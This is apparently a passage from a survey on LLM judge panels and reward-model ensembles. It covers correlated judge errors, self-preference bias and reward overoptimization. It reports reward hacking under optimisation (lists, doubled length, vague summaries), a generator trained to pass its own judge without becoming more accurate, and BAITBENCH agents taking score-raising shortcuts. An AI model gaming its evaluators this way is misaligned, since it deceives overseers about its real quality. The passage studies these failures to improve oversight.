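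Adding annotators would not remove a misreading that most people share. Afrin and Shihab propose a correction that uses two references with independent noise. The researcher measures one judge's errors against the first reference and the other judge's against the second, so the two measurements no longer share any noise. This works well in simulations. In practice, the two references have to make errors for different reasons, and good pairs are scarce. When the researchers compared two models from different families as references, the correlation between their scores was 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Without an answer key, then, answers that one model scored higher tended to get slightly lower scores from the other.

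Human annotators labelled the same contested items, and Kohli estimates that ten of their labels per item are worth 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice the models' count. This suggests that contested items alone don't reduce the count to two. However, the comparison favours people because the ten labels are drawn at random from the same 100 that define the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as the truth. Individual annotators may also be more careless than the models, which would raise the count because carelessness is independent from person to person.

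### Different developers, similar mistakes

Using seven model families did little to make Kohli's judges independent. On MNLI, pairs of judges from the same developer had a correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. With one judge from each family, the number of independent votes fell to 1.93. However, the panel had only two same-developer pairs, so this is weak evidence on whether family matters.

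Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared far more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On the Hugging Face questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On HELM, it was 60%, compared with 33%.

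Random picking is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone who doesn't know the answer. The reason for the agreement hardly matters for a judge panel, since a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges make.

Kim and colleagues then examined which pairs of models agreed most. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer raised the agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by another 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in both models' accuracy was associated with an increase of 13.5. The effect of family therefore depends on which models are compared, and the most accurate models tend to give the same wrong answers whoever made them. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the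 same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Mistakes in the answer key could again explain part of the link with accuracy. As two models improve, a growing share of their recorded errors will be correct answers that the key marks wrong, and the models will agree on these because both are right. Neither leaderboard result rules this out.

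Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of two-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of just their final choices.

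Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so the trend isn't just due to better models getting only the hard questions wrong. The researchers warn that this similarity could weaken panels of judges as models improve.

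The 32-judge study provides a rough check on that warning. Applying the vote formula in reverse to the study's counts gives average correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's older models on the same datasets. Goel and colleagues predicted a difference in this direction, but the two panels also differ in which developers they include and how many models come from each.

Similarity also affects a critic that works alone. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' true accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of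 the questions (51% against 41%). The bias extended to similar models from other families. This can happen because, as Kim and colleagues explain, a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will accept the wrong answer. A developer who picks a critic from another family should therefore check which mistakes it shares with the generator, because the company name is a poor guide to this.

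The same advice applies to choosing a panel. Li and colleagues compared random nine-judge panels with panels that had at most one judge per developer. The one-per-developer panels scored 0.11 higher on their measure of variety for SNLI and AlphaNLI, where typical scores were about 4.5, and no higher for MNLI. Choosing judges by their actual errors helped more. For panels of five and seven, the researchers started with the most accurate judges and searched for the best swap of one or two members. In every case they found a swap that improved both variety and accuracy.

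On SNLI, for example, the seven most accurate judges had a combined accuracy of 85.9%. The search replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max, which ranked first and fourth, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked 30th and last. This raised the panel's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, because the weaker judges made different mistakes from the five that remained. Li and colleagues chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new ones. Finding such a swap also requires labelled examples.

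## Reward-model ensembles: what averaging removes under search

Kohli's nine judges and Li's 32 judges scored fixed sets of items, whereas a revision loop, a best-of-n selector or a training run searches for outputs that the panel will score highly. Most experiments on this kind of search use reward models, because they are fast enough to score thousands of candidates. Researchers usually call a panel of reward models an ensemble.

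### The peak in true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how target quality changes as optimisation continues. Human ratings at every step would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

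The proxy's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. To measure the amount of optimisation, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far a model's outputs have moved from their original distribution. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, which gives 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, these curves fit the gold score:

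best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β the later damage. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then checked that it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimizing against them did less damage. More training comparisons also helped, but the 2022 experiments produced no explicit law for the amount of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts to measure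 quality.

In the 2022 experiments, a generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. The peak did shift with the size of the proxy. A limit on rounds would therefore need resetting for each checker. It might carry over from one generator to another, though two sizes are weak evidence. The KL penalty, which developers add to keep a model close to its starting point, only stopped the model earlier on the same curve. In both cases the researchers located the peak with the gold score, which a developer doesn't have.

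Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall in true reward. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high score still raises the true reward, though part of the gain in score is noise. A fall requires a different kind of error. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

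### Five reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and an ensemble of five proxies instead of one. The generator had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the gold model 7 billion. The proxies in each ensemble had the same architecture and training data and differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs the researchers reversed 25% of the gold model's labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

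They compared three ways of combining the five scores. The first takes their mean. The second, the worst-case rule, takes the lowest score. The third, the variance penalty, takes the mean and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, where the developer chooses λ.

Suppose one answer scores 9, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and another scores 4.8 from all five models. The first answer wins on the mean, 5 to 4.8, but loses under the worst-case rule, 4 to 4.8. The variance of its scores is 4, so with λ = 0.5 its penalised score is 3 and it loses again. Both conservative rules protect against a single model that badly overrates an answer. If all five models give the first answer a 9, it wins under every rule.

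In the best-of-n runs, Coste and colleagues selected from up to 12,500 candidates. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single proxy, and by about 75% when some labels were wrong. The gold score never fell when the ensemble used the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, but it did fall when the ensemble used the mean and some labels were wrong.

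In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules alone reduced the fall, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance. The fall did not return when Coste and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, and they conclude that their ensembles remove the need to stop early. Ensembles of four or five members gave most of the benefit.

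A developer could not have achieved this by picking the best proxy in advance. In one set of five proxies, the one with the worst fit to held-out comparisons withstood optimisation, while some with a better fit did not.

The outputs the researchers print are less reassuring than the scores. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a model trained against a single proxy kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma was a major hub. The model trained with the variance penalty repeated itself less, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. One example can't establish a pattern, but it shows that an ensemble can suppress an obvious hack and leave a factual error in place.

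The gold model is also a reward model, so if it and the proxies all score a feature too highly, the result counts as an improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues had warned that results from such a set-up might not transfer to real use because reward models can be strongly correlated.

### Different pretraining and human preferences

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether more varied ensembles do better. The Google team pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as an assistant, used human preferences as training data. The third was writing news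 summaries that agree with their source.

The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed more on outputs that one of them had selected. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points higher than a single draw. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by other models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. Part of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the model that picked the summaries, and models with the same pretraining shared some of its error.

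Each ensemble had five reward models, which differed either in fine-tuning only or in pretraining. When the mean of their scores was used to pick the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the pick beat the unoptimised model's summary on 90.0% of posts with different pretraining and 87.3% with different fine-tuning only, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. For assistant replies, picked from 32 candidates, the figures were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9% in the same order.

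The differences were larger in reinforcement learning with small reward models. The table shows the average score a larger reward model gave the assistant's replies when the reward models used in training had 220 million parameters. A weaker KL penalty allows more optimisation. Each ensemble used the mean of its members' scores.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Five with different fine-tuning | Five with different pretraining |
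|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the ensembles gave almost no benefit. Ensembles whose members were pretrained differently delayed the fall and made it much smaller, but did not prevent it. With larger reward models, these ensembles showed no fall in the range Eisenstein and colleagues tested.

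The larger reward model that produced these ratings was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those data, as a judge. Its ratings also favoured the ensembles, but they showed more decline under reinforcement learning. For best-of-32 assistant replies, its ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble. People supplied the preference data but did not rate the optimised outputs.

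The conservative rules did less well here than in the earlier experiment. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the worst-case rule generally did worse. One possible reason is that a single faulty model has far fewer chances to distort the mean when selecting from 64 candidates than from 12,500.

### Hacks that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how the outputs changed during reinforcement learning. The share of the assistant's replies written as lists rose to about 50%, both with the ensemble and when three of its five members were each used alone. In the human preference data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies. The annotators had not favoured lists, so the reward models' bias towards them must have arisen less directly.

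The Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, but optimisation took both far beyond anything in the preference data. For the news summaries, the reward models scored only whether a summary agreed with its source, and training produced short summaries with fewer numbers. Such summaries make few claims that could be wrong, as does the headache answer that ended as "consult a doctor or pharmacist".

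Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so neither the lowest score nor the variance could flag them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement within an ensemble is a good guide to uncertainty on outputs that resemble the training data but a poor one on outputs far from it, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way. Optimisation moves outputs far from the training data.

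### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab give a simple account of what an ensemble can and can't remove. In their model, judge j's error on an output is

eⱼ = c + uⱼ

where c is an error that all the judges share and uⱼ is the judge's own. The parts are independent of one another and average zero across outputs. For a panel of J judges,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

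expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean. Adding judges shrinks Var(u)/J towards zero but doesn't change Var(c). Disagreement doesn't include the shared error c, because c shifts every score and the mean by the same amount, so subtracting the mean from each score removes it.

The table applies the formulas to five judges whose errors each have a total variance of 1, so the shared variance equals the correlation between any two judges' errors.

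| Shared variance | Individual variance | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The average is most reliable for the panel that disagrees most and least reliable for the panel that agrees almost perfectly. A developer who treats disagreement as an alarm would therefore get the most warnings from the best panel, and couldn't discover the mistake from the scores alone.

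This account also helps reconcile the two ensemble experiments. Models that differ only in fine-tuning share whatever errors come from pretraining, so those errors belong to c. If the models also differ in pretraining, some of these errors differ between models, and averaging reduces them. Errors from the preference data stay in c either way.

Disagreement between proxies can still help against errors that individual proxies make. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the variance among the five proxies almost tripled when a model trained against their mean with clean labels, and grew far less when training penalised it. The penalty stopped the model from exploiting single faulty proxies, but it can't steer training away from an error that leaves the variance low.

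Other evidence on using disagreement as a warning is mostly discouraging. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, and using that uncertainty to choose which examples to label worked no better than choosing at random. The members of that ensemble shared a pretrained model, which probably weakened the warning. Afrin and Shihab also trained a generator on prompts that divided their judges and compared it with one trained on random prompts. The difference in held-out score was 0.023 (95% interval −0.023 to 0.069). They had only three pairs of training runs, too few to show either a benefit or its absence.

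### How far search can inflate a score

Suppose a system draws K candidates and returns the one with the highest average score from the panel. The overstatement is the amount by which that score exceeds the candidate's true quality. If v is the variance of the panel's average error, Afrin and Shihab prove that

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

This leaves out any bonus the judges give to every answer to the same prompt. The proof also assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v.

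The chosen candidate's error can't exceed the largest error among the K candidates. Under the assumption about large errors, the expected value of that largest error is at most (log K)/t + tv/2 for any positive t. This expression is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v), which gives the bound.

In the table's example, each judge's error has a variance of 1. The last two columns give actual averages for the special case where true quality also has a variance of 1, quality and errors are normally distributed, and quality is independent of the errors. Quality is measured relative to the average candidate.

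| Judges | Candidates (K) | v | Bound on overstatement | Average overstatement | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16 | 1.00 | 2.35 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Five, correlated at 0.4 | 16 | 0.52 | 1.70 | 0.74 | 1.43 |
| Unlimited, correlated at 0.4 | 16 | 0.40 | 1.49 | 0.60 | 1.49 |
| Five, independent | 16 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 | 1.61 |
| One | 4 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

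Adding four judges correlated at 0.4, about the level in Kohli's panel, lowers the bound from 2.35 to 1.70. Adding more judges at that correlation could not bring it below 1.49, although five independent judges would bring it to 1.05. Keeping one judge and cutting the candidates from 16 to 4 lowers it to 1.67. The two changes have similar effects because cutting the candidates halves log K, while adding the four correlated judges roughly halves v.

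The panel gives the user better answers than reducing the search does, though. Five correlated judges choosing from 16 candidates return an answer with an average quality of 1.43, while one judge choosing from 4 returns one of 0.73. Less search makes the score more accurate partly by leaving out good candidates. If evaluation takes little compute and the errors behave as they do in this example, the panel is clearly the better choice.

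But with errors like these, more search never makes the chosen answer worse on average, so the example leaves out the falling part of the curve that Gao and colleagues found. Where a checker greatly overrates certain rare outputs, as Wahi's checker A did, less search can protect quality as well as honesty. A developer can't tell from the bound which situation applies.

These are also upper bounds on the average overstatement, not predictions of it. In simulations by Afrin and Shihab with normally distributed errors, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. A panel with a lower bound could still do worse in practice than one with a higher bound.

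In a revision loop, each new version responds to the comments and scores on earlier ones. The bound still holds under the much stronger assumption that, given everything so far, the panel's error on the next version averages zero and large errors remain as rare as before. This assumption fails in the headache example, because anyone who had followed the first two rounds could have expected the critic to overrate the next version. Afrin and Shihab note that repeated training can break the assumption in the same way, by moving a model towards outputs on which the judges are no longer calibrated.

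### Audits with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested their account on five reward models from three families: three versions of DeBERTa, one Gemma and one Mistral. In one audit, two small generators each wrote 32 candidates for each of 200 prompts. They measured quality with a Llama reward model outside the panel. The table gives the results on a standardised scale. The loss in quality is the gap between the chosen candidate and the best of the 32.

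| Generator | Overstatement, one judge | Overstatement, four judges | Loss in quality, one judge | Loss in quality, four judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.27 | 0.69 | 1.72 | 1.45 |

The four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. They reduced the overstatement by 33% and 46%, but the loss in quality by only 10% and 16%. A panel can thus reduce overstatement considerably without choosing much better answers. The audit tested only one panel of four, so some of the improvement may be due to the particular judges in it. The Llama model's errors also affect every figure.

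A second audit avoided both problems by testing all 31 possible panels of the five judges on grade-school mathematics, where an answer key settles what is correct. SmolLM2, which has 360 million parameters, wrote 32 answers to each problem and got about 3% of them right. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct answer among the 32. Averaging all five judges picked a correct answer on 12 problems, compared with 9 for a single judge chosen for its results on separate problems. The worst-case rule and a variance-based penalty each picked a correct answer on 13, and the most elaborate method, which is meant to model the judges' shared errors, did so on 11.

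None of these rules differed significantly from the plain mean. The panel of five was right on 2.8 percentage points more problems than a single judge, averaged over all possible single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The benefit is probably real, but even the full panel missed a correct answer on 32 of the 44 problems that had one. The generator was also so weak that the result may not generalize to stronger systems.

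Afrin and Shihab also derived a way to certify a limit on the panel's error from labelled examples, without assuming that the errors are close to normally distributed. They used two answers to each of 80 problems and calculated a limit for 855 combinations of panel, rule and number of candidates. Every limit was as large as the scoring scale allowed, and therefore uninformative. They estimate that a useful certificate would require about 100,000 labelled pairs.

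## Grade-school mathematics: judges from other families and a unanimous panel

Averaging removes only the errors that judges don't share, so a developer wants a critic that has little in common with the generator. The usual advice is to pick one from another model family. Language models tend to favour their own answers, and they seem to catch more mistakes in answers from other families. Most of the evidence for this comes from judges that nobody was optimising against. A 2026 study of school mathematics problems tested the advice by training a model to satisfy one judge and then giving its answers to other judges.

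### Judges that favour their own answers

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from two collections. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by a person or another model, without being told who had written which. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and higher scores mean the model favoured its own summaries, GPT-4 scored 0.71 on one collection and 0.91 on the other, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.58 and 0.43. Llama 2 scored almost exactly 0.5, but mainly because it chose by position. It reversed 89% of its choices when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries.

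The researchers did not collect human ratings, so they cannot rule out that GPT-4 simply wrote better summaries. But they have indirect evidence of bias. When two models judged the same pairs, their average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so on some pairs each must have preferred its own. Training a model to recognise its own summaries also made it prefer them more.

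*The Judge Is Not Impartial* accounts for answer quality by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing the writers' names. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. The comparison can't show which rankings were right, though, because a judge that alone knew the correct treatment would also rank its own answer higher than the others did.

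Judges can favour their own output even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say that failing code had passed when GPT-5 had written it as when an unrelated model had. This was the most extreme result among the 12 judges. On a separate set of formatting and wording instructions, only two judges showed a statistically significant bias. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias there but did not eliminate it.

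Other researchers think much of this self-preference is ordinary error. A judge that wrongly votes for its own answer might have voted for the same mistake from any model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests this with a control group and finds that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the control level, over 37,448 comparisons. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) concludes that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better, and that the harmful cases cluster on questions the judge gets wrong. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) finds differences of only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 when a GPT and a Claude model graded each other's answers with a rubric.

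The cause hardly matters in a revision loop, because a critic that makes the same mistake as the generator will approve that mistake whether or not the critic recognises the generator's style.

### Checking another family's answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a judge helps when a system keeps drawing answers until the judge accepts one. They used 37 models and nine sets of questions with known answers, covering mathematics, logic puzzles and factual knowledge. If the generator is right with probability A, and the judge has a false acceptance rate of a and a false rejection rate of r, the share of accepted answers that are right is

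A(1 − r) / (A(1 − r) + (1 − A)a)

The gain is this share minus A. Suppose the generator is right half the time and the judge accepts 90% of right answers. If the judge also accepts 40% of wrong answers, 69% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 19 percentage points. If it accepts 80% of wrong answers, the gain is only 3 points.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family. Even between families, judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the generator's. Self-checking may have added so little partly because some models already do it while solving. The Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" in 96% of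 their solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The averages probably exaggerate the benefit of using a checker from another family. A strong model that checks its own work has few mistakes to remove, and these tend to be on hard problems. When it checks other families, it sees many answers from weaker models. The study also defines families unusually. It counts a developer's unfinished and finished models as separate families, and its DeepSeek models are mostly Qwen models trained on DeepSeek's output. The finding about similar solutions is therefore a better guide than the family names.

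In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) found little sign that the judge's model family matters when the judge has other evidence. They gave seven AI agents small data sets and asked them to build models that predict a value. Each task offered a shortcut that raised the public score but not a hidden one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether each submission had cheated, and on average found that 57.1% had.

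Both judges assessed agents from their own families. On agents from other developers, the GPT judge flagged 53.3% of runs and the Claude judge 48.6%, a difference of 4.7 points. On runs by GPT-5.4 itself, the difference shrank to 2.2 points, so the GPT judge was about 2.5 points more lenient than expected. By the same calculation, the Claude judge was 0.8 points more lenient towards Claude agents. Neither result is statistically significant, although the interval for GPT only just includes zero. GLM-5.2, a judge from a family with no agent in the test, flagged a similar share of runs, 59.5%.

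These judges saw the hidden scores, which largely revealed the cheating, whereas a critic in a revision loop usually sees only the answer. People labelled a small set of deliberately difficult runs. The two judges agreed on 23 of these runs, and their verdict matched the human label in only 18.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on school word problems with whole-number answers. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them without an answer key. Zhou then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. To measure accuracy, Zhou checked the model's answers to 1,319 new questions against an answer key that played no part in the training.

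To leave room for mistakes, Zhou switched off the model's reasoning and asked for short answers, which held its accuracy to about 20%. Training raised the judge's pass rate from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter than before and neatly set out, but contained arithmetic errors.

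The judge's verdicts caused this, not the training method. When Zhou used the same method but rewarded correct answers, the pass rate stayed level and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

The gap between pass rate and accuracy follows from the judge's error rates:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − A)a − Ar

An accuracy of 20%, a false acceptance rate of 91% and a false rejection rate of 3.5% give a gap of 72 points between pass rate and accuracy, close to the 73.5 that Zhou measured over three runs. Because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, the gap can't exceed 100% minus the accuracy, so there is little room for inflation when the generator is usually right. With reasoning switched on, the model was 84% accurate before training on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was 8.6 points. On a set of factual questions, where accuracy was 89%, there was no inflation.

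### Outside judges and a unanimous panel

Zhou next showed the answers to judges that had not been used in training. The table gives results from one of the three runs, including each judge's discrimination (its acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones).

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Discrimination before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
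| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, unanimous | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The Llama judge was stricter than the self-judge but hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It did much better in the second column of percentages, but it also rejected about 35% of right answers, whereas the self-judge rejected under 4%. If 20% of the answers are right, then about 22% of those the Llama judge accepts are right, compared with 21% for the self-judge. The Gemma judge, also from another family, did worse than the self-judge on both measures. Qwen3-14B, a larger relative of the generator, was the most discerning judge after training, though it still accepted 77% of wrong answers.

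The unanimous panel accepted 55% of wrong answers in this run and 65% on average across the three runs. Its strictest member, Llama, accepted 57% on its own, so adding the other two judges lowered the rate by less than two percentage points. Even if the three judges had erred independently at the same rates, the panel would still have accepted 47%, because each judge accepted so many wrong answers.

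Before training, the panel's error rate was 44%, whereas it would have been 24% if the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates. Unanimity also did better on computer programs that the generator had written without training against a judge. A panel of two Qwen models and Gemma accepted 16% of these programs that were wrong, while its strictest member accepted 26%. Independent errors would have reduced the panel's rate to about 7%. A unanimous panel can therefore screen out a fair number of ordinary mistakes, but it offered little protection once training had produced more convincing ones.

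Using the outside judges during training did not solve the problem either. On the same 128 test questions, the gap between pass rate and accuracy ended at 40 points when the Llama judge supplied the verdicts and 61 points when the Qwen model judged itself. Some of the reduction comes from Llama being stricter from the start.

Zhou also trained the generator against the whole panel, counting an answer as accepted only if all three judges passed it. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not improve. Qwen3-14B, which Zhou had kept out of the training, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. Training against one judge had raised Qwen3-14B's rate only to 77%, though on a larger set of questions. Qwen3-14B is related to both the generator and one panel member, so it was a weak test of whether the answers would fool an unrelated judge.

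### Why a better voting rule may not help

Zhou argues mathematically that this failure is not specific to unanimity. The argument assumes that each judge accepts an answer more often the more plausible it looks, and that the judges err independently on equally plausible answers. It covers any voting rule under which an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection, including majority, unanimity and weighted votes with positive weights. Under these conditions, the panel also accepts wrong answers more often as they become more plausible, and it accepts nearly all of those that nearly always convince every judge.

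For example, suppose three judges each independently accept clumsy mistakes 20% of the time and convincing ones 95% of the time. A unanimous panel then accepts 0.8% of clumsy mistakes and 86% of convincing ones. If 10% of the generator's mistakes are convincing, the panel accepts 9% of all mistakes. If training raises that share to 90%, the panel accepts 77%. With a majority vote, the same change raises the acceptance rate from 19% to 90%.

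In this example, the judges' votes are independent within each group, which is the best case for the panel. The judges still err together because training has changed the mix of mistakes.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that judges can assess only how plausible an answer looks. A judge that runs the code, looks up the fact or solves the problem might reject a convincing wrong answer, and under a unanimous rule that one rejection would block it. The argument also doesn't show how many mistakes can convince every judge, or whether training will find them. Llama still rejected 43% of the wrong answers after training, so the generator had not reached the point where every judge accepts almost everything. Adding a judge that checks answers differently is more useful than adding another that assesses plausibility, which would leave the panel with the same weakness.

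### Answering before judging

Zhou tried several instructions for judging the trained generator's answers. The same small Qwen model judged far better when it had to give its own answer first.

| Procedure | Wrong answers accepted | Questions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Score the answer shown | 91% | 1,319 |
| Solve the problem again, and reject if uncertain | 71.9% | 128 |
| Write down an answer, then accept only a match | 1.2% | 128 |
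| Solve without seeing the generator's answer, then accept only a match | 1.0% | 1,319 |

In the third procedure, the judge could see the generator's answer throughout but had to write "My answer:" and a number before comparing the two. About 90 of the 128 answers were wrong, so 1.2% is roughly one mistake. The result without the answer in view is more reliable because it covers over 1,000 wrong answers. That judge also accepted 97% of right answers, for a discrimination of 0.96. The change also raised Llama's discrimination from 0.08 to 0.91.

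A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can pass a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer itself. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, provided that seeing the answer doesn't influence it. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so its limit was about 7%. But when told only to solve the problem again, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou takes this as evidence that seeing the answer influenced the judge's own solution.

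That is probably part of the explanation, but the procedures differ in other ways. Under the successful ones, the verdict depends on whether the numbers match, so the judge can't reason its way to approving a different number. The judge may also have been able to reason at greater length. In a later set of runs, the ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens (short pieces of text), while the judge that solved the problem had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning switched on.

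Zhou also used the judge's independent answers as the training signal. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, before or after training. Training on this signal prevented the inflated score but hardly changed the generator's accuracy.

The experiment favoured this method because the judge could solve 93% of the problems and the generator, with its reasoning switched off, only about 20%. In normal use, the generator would reason too, so its remaining mistakes would be on harder problems, where a copy of the same model might well reach the same wrong answer. A judge from another family could help, but it might also reach that answer. If a judge were wrong on half of the questions the generator missed, and on those gave the same wrong answer at the 42% rate that Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard, it would accept 21% of the generator's mistakes. Accidental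 matches should be rarer with whole-number answers because there are more possible wrong answers.

### Choosing the best of 16 programs

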